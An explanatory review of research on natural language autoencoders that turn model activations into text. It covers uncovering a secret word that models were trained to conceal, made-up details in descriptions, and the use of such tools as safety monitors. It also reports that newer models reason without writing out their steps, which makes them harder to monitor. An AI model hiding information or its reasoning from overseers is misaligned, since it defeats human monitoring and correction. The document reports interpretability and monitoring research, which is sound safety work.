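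Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had already been trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

### How activation descriptions go wrong

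The descriptions can still contain made-up details. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text. Because false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions rather than relying on single claims.

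Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "cake" when the activation is about bread. The reconstructor can learn what "cake" stands for and recover the activation perfectly, but a person reading the description would think the activation is about cake. Šekrst and Geld object to this gap between identifying an activation and describing it. They argue that it brings back the problem the tool was meant to solve, since a fluent account of a process again takes the place of evidence about it.

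*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at sorting them into categories. The descriptions evidently did not convey some of the information in the activations in a form the reader could use.

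*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that more training with the standard method makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also adds more details that the context doesn't support. Measuring only usefulness would miss the second effect. In the paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit the description instead of guessing one. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

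In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to try to recover the original text from the activation and a separate model to answer questions using only the recovered text. A person can read that text and see what an answer is based on. This approach outperformed the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and up to 9.3 points at recovering their details.

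Recovering the text shows what information the activation contains, but not how the model used it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* judges each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and states that this does not test whether the description captures the model's later computation. A true description could therefore mention a red light that had no effect on the answer, much as a car's attention can fall on a region that doesn't affect its driving. To find out whether the red light mattered, researchers would have to alter the part of the activation that represents it and see whether the answer changes.

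### Use in monitoring

An imperfect description is easier to tolerate in monitoring than in a notice to someone refused a loan. A monitor flags behaviour that deserves a closer look, and an investigator can check the flag against other evidence. False alarms waste time, though missed problems can be more serious.

Interest in such monitors has grown because written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

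When Anthropic introduced its autoencoders in May 2026, they required too much compute to be practical for describing every token of a long conversation or monitoring a model throughout training, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
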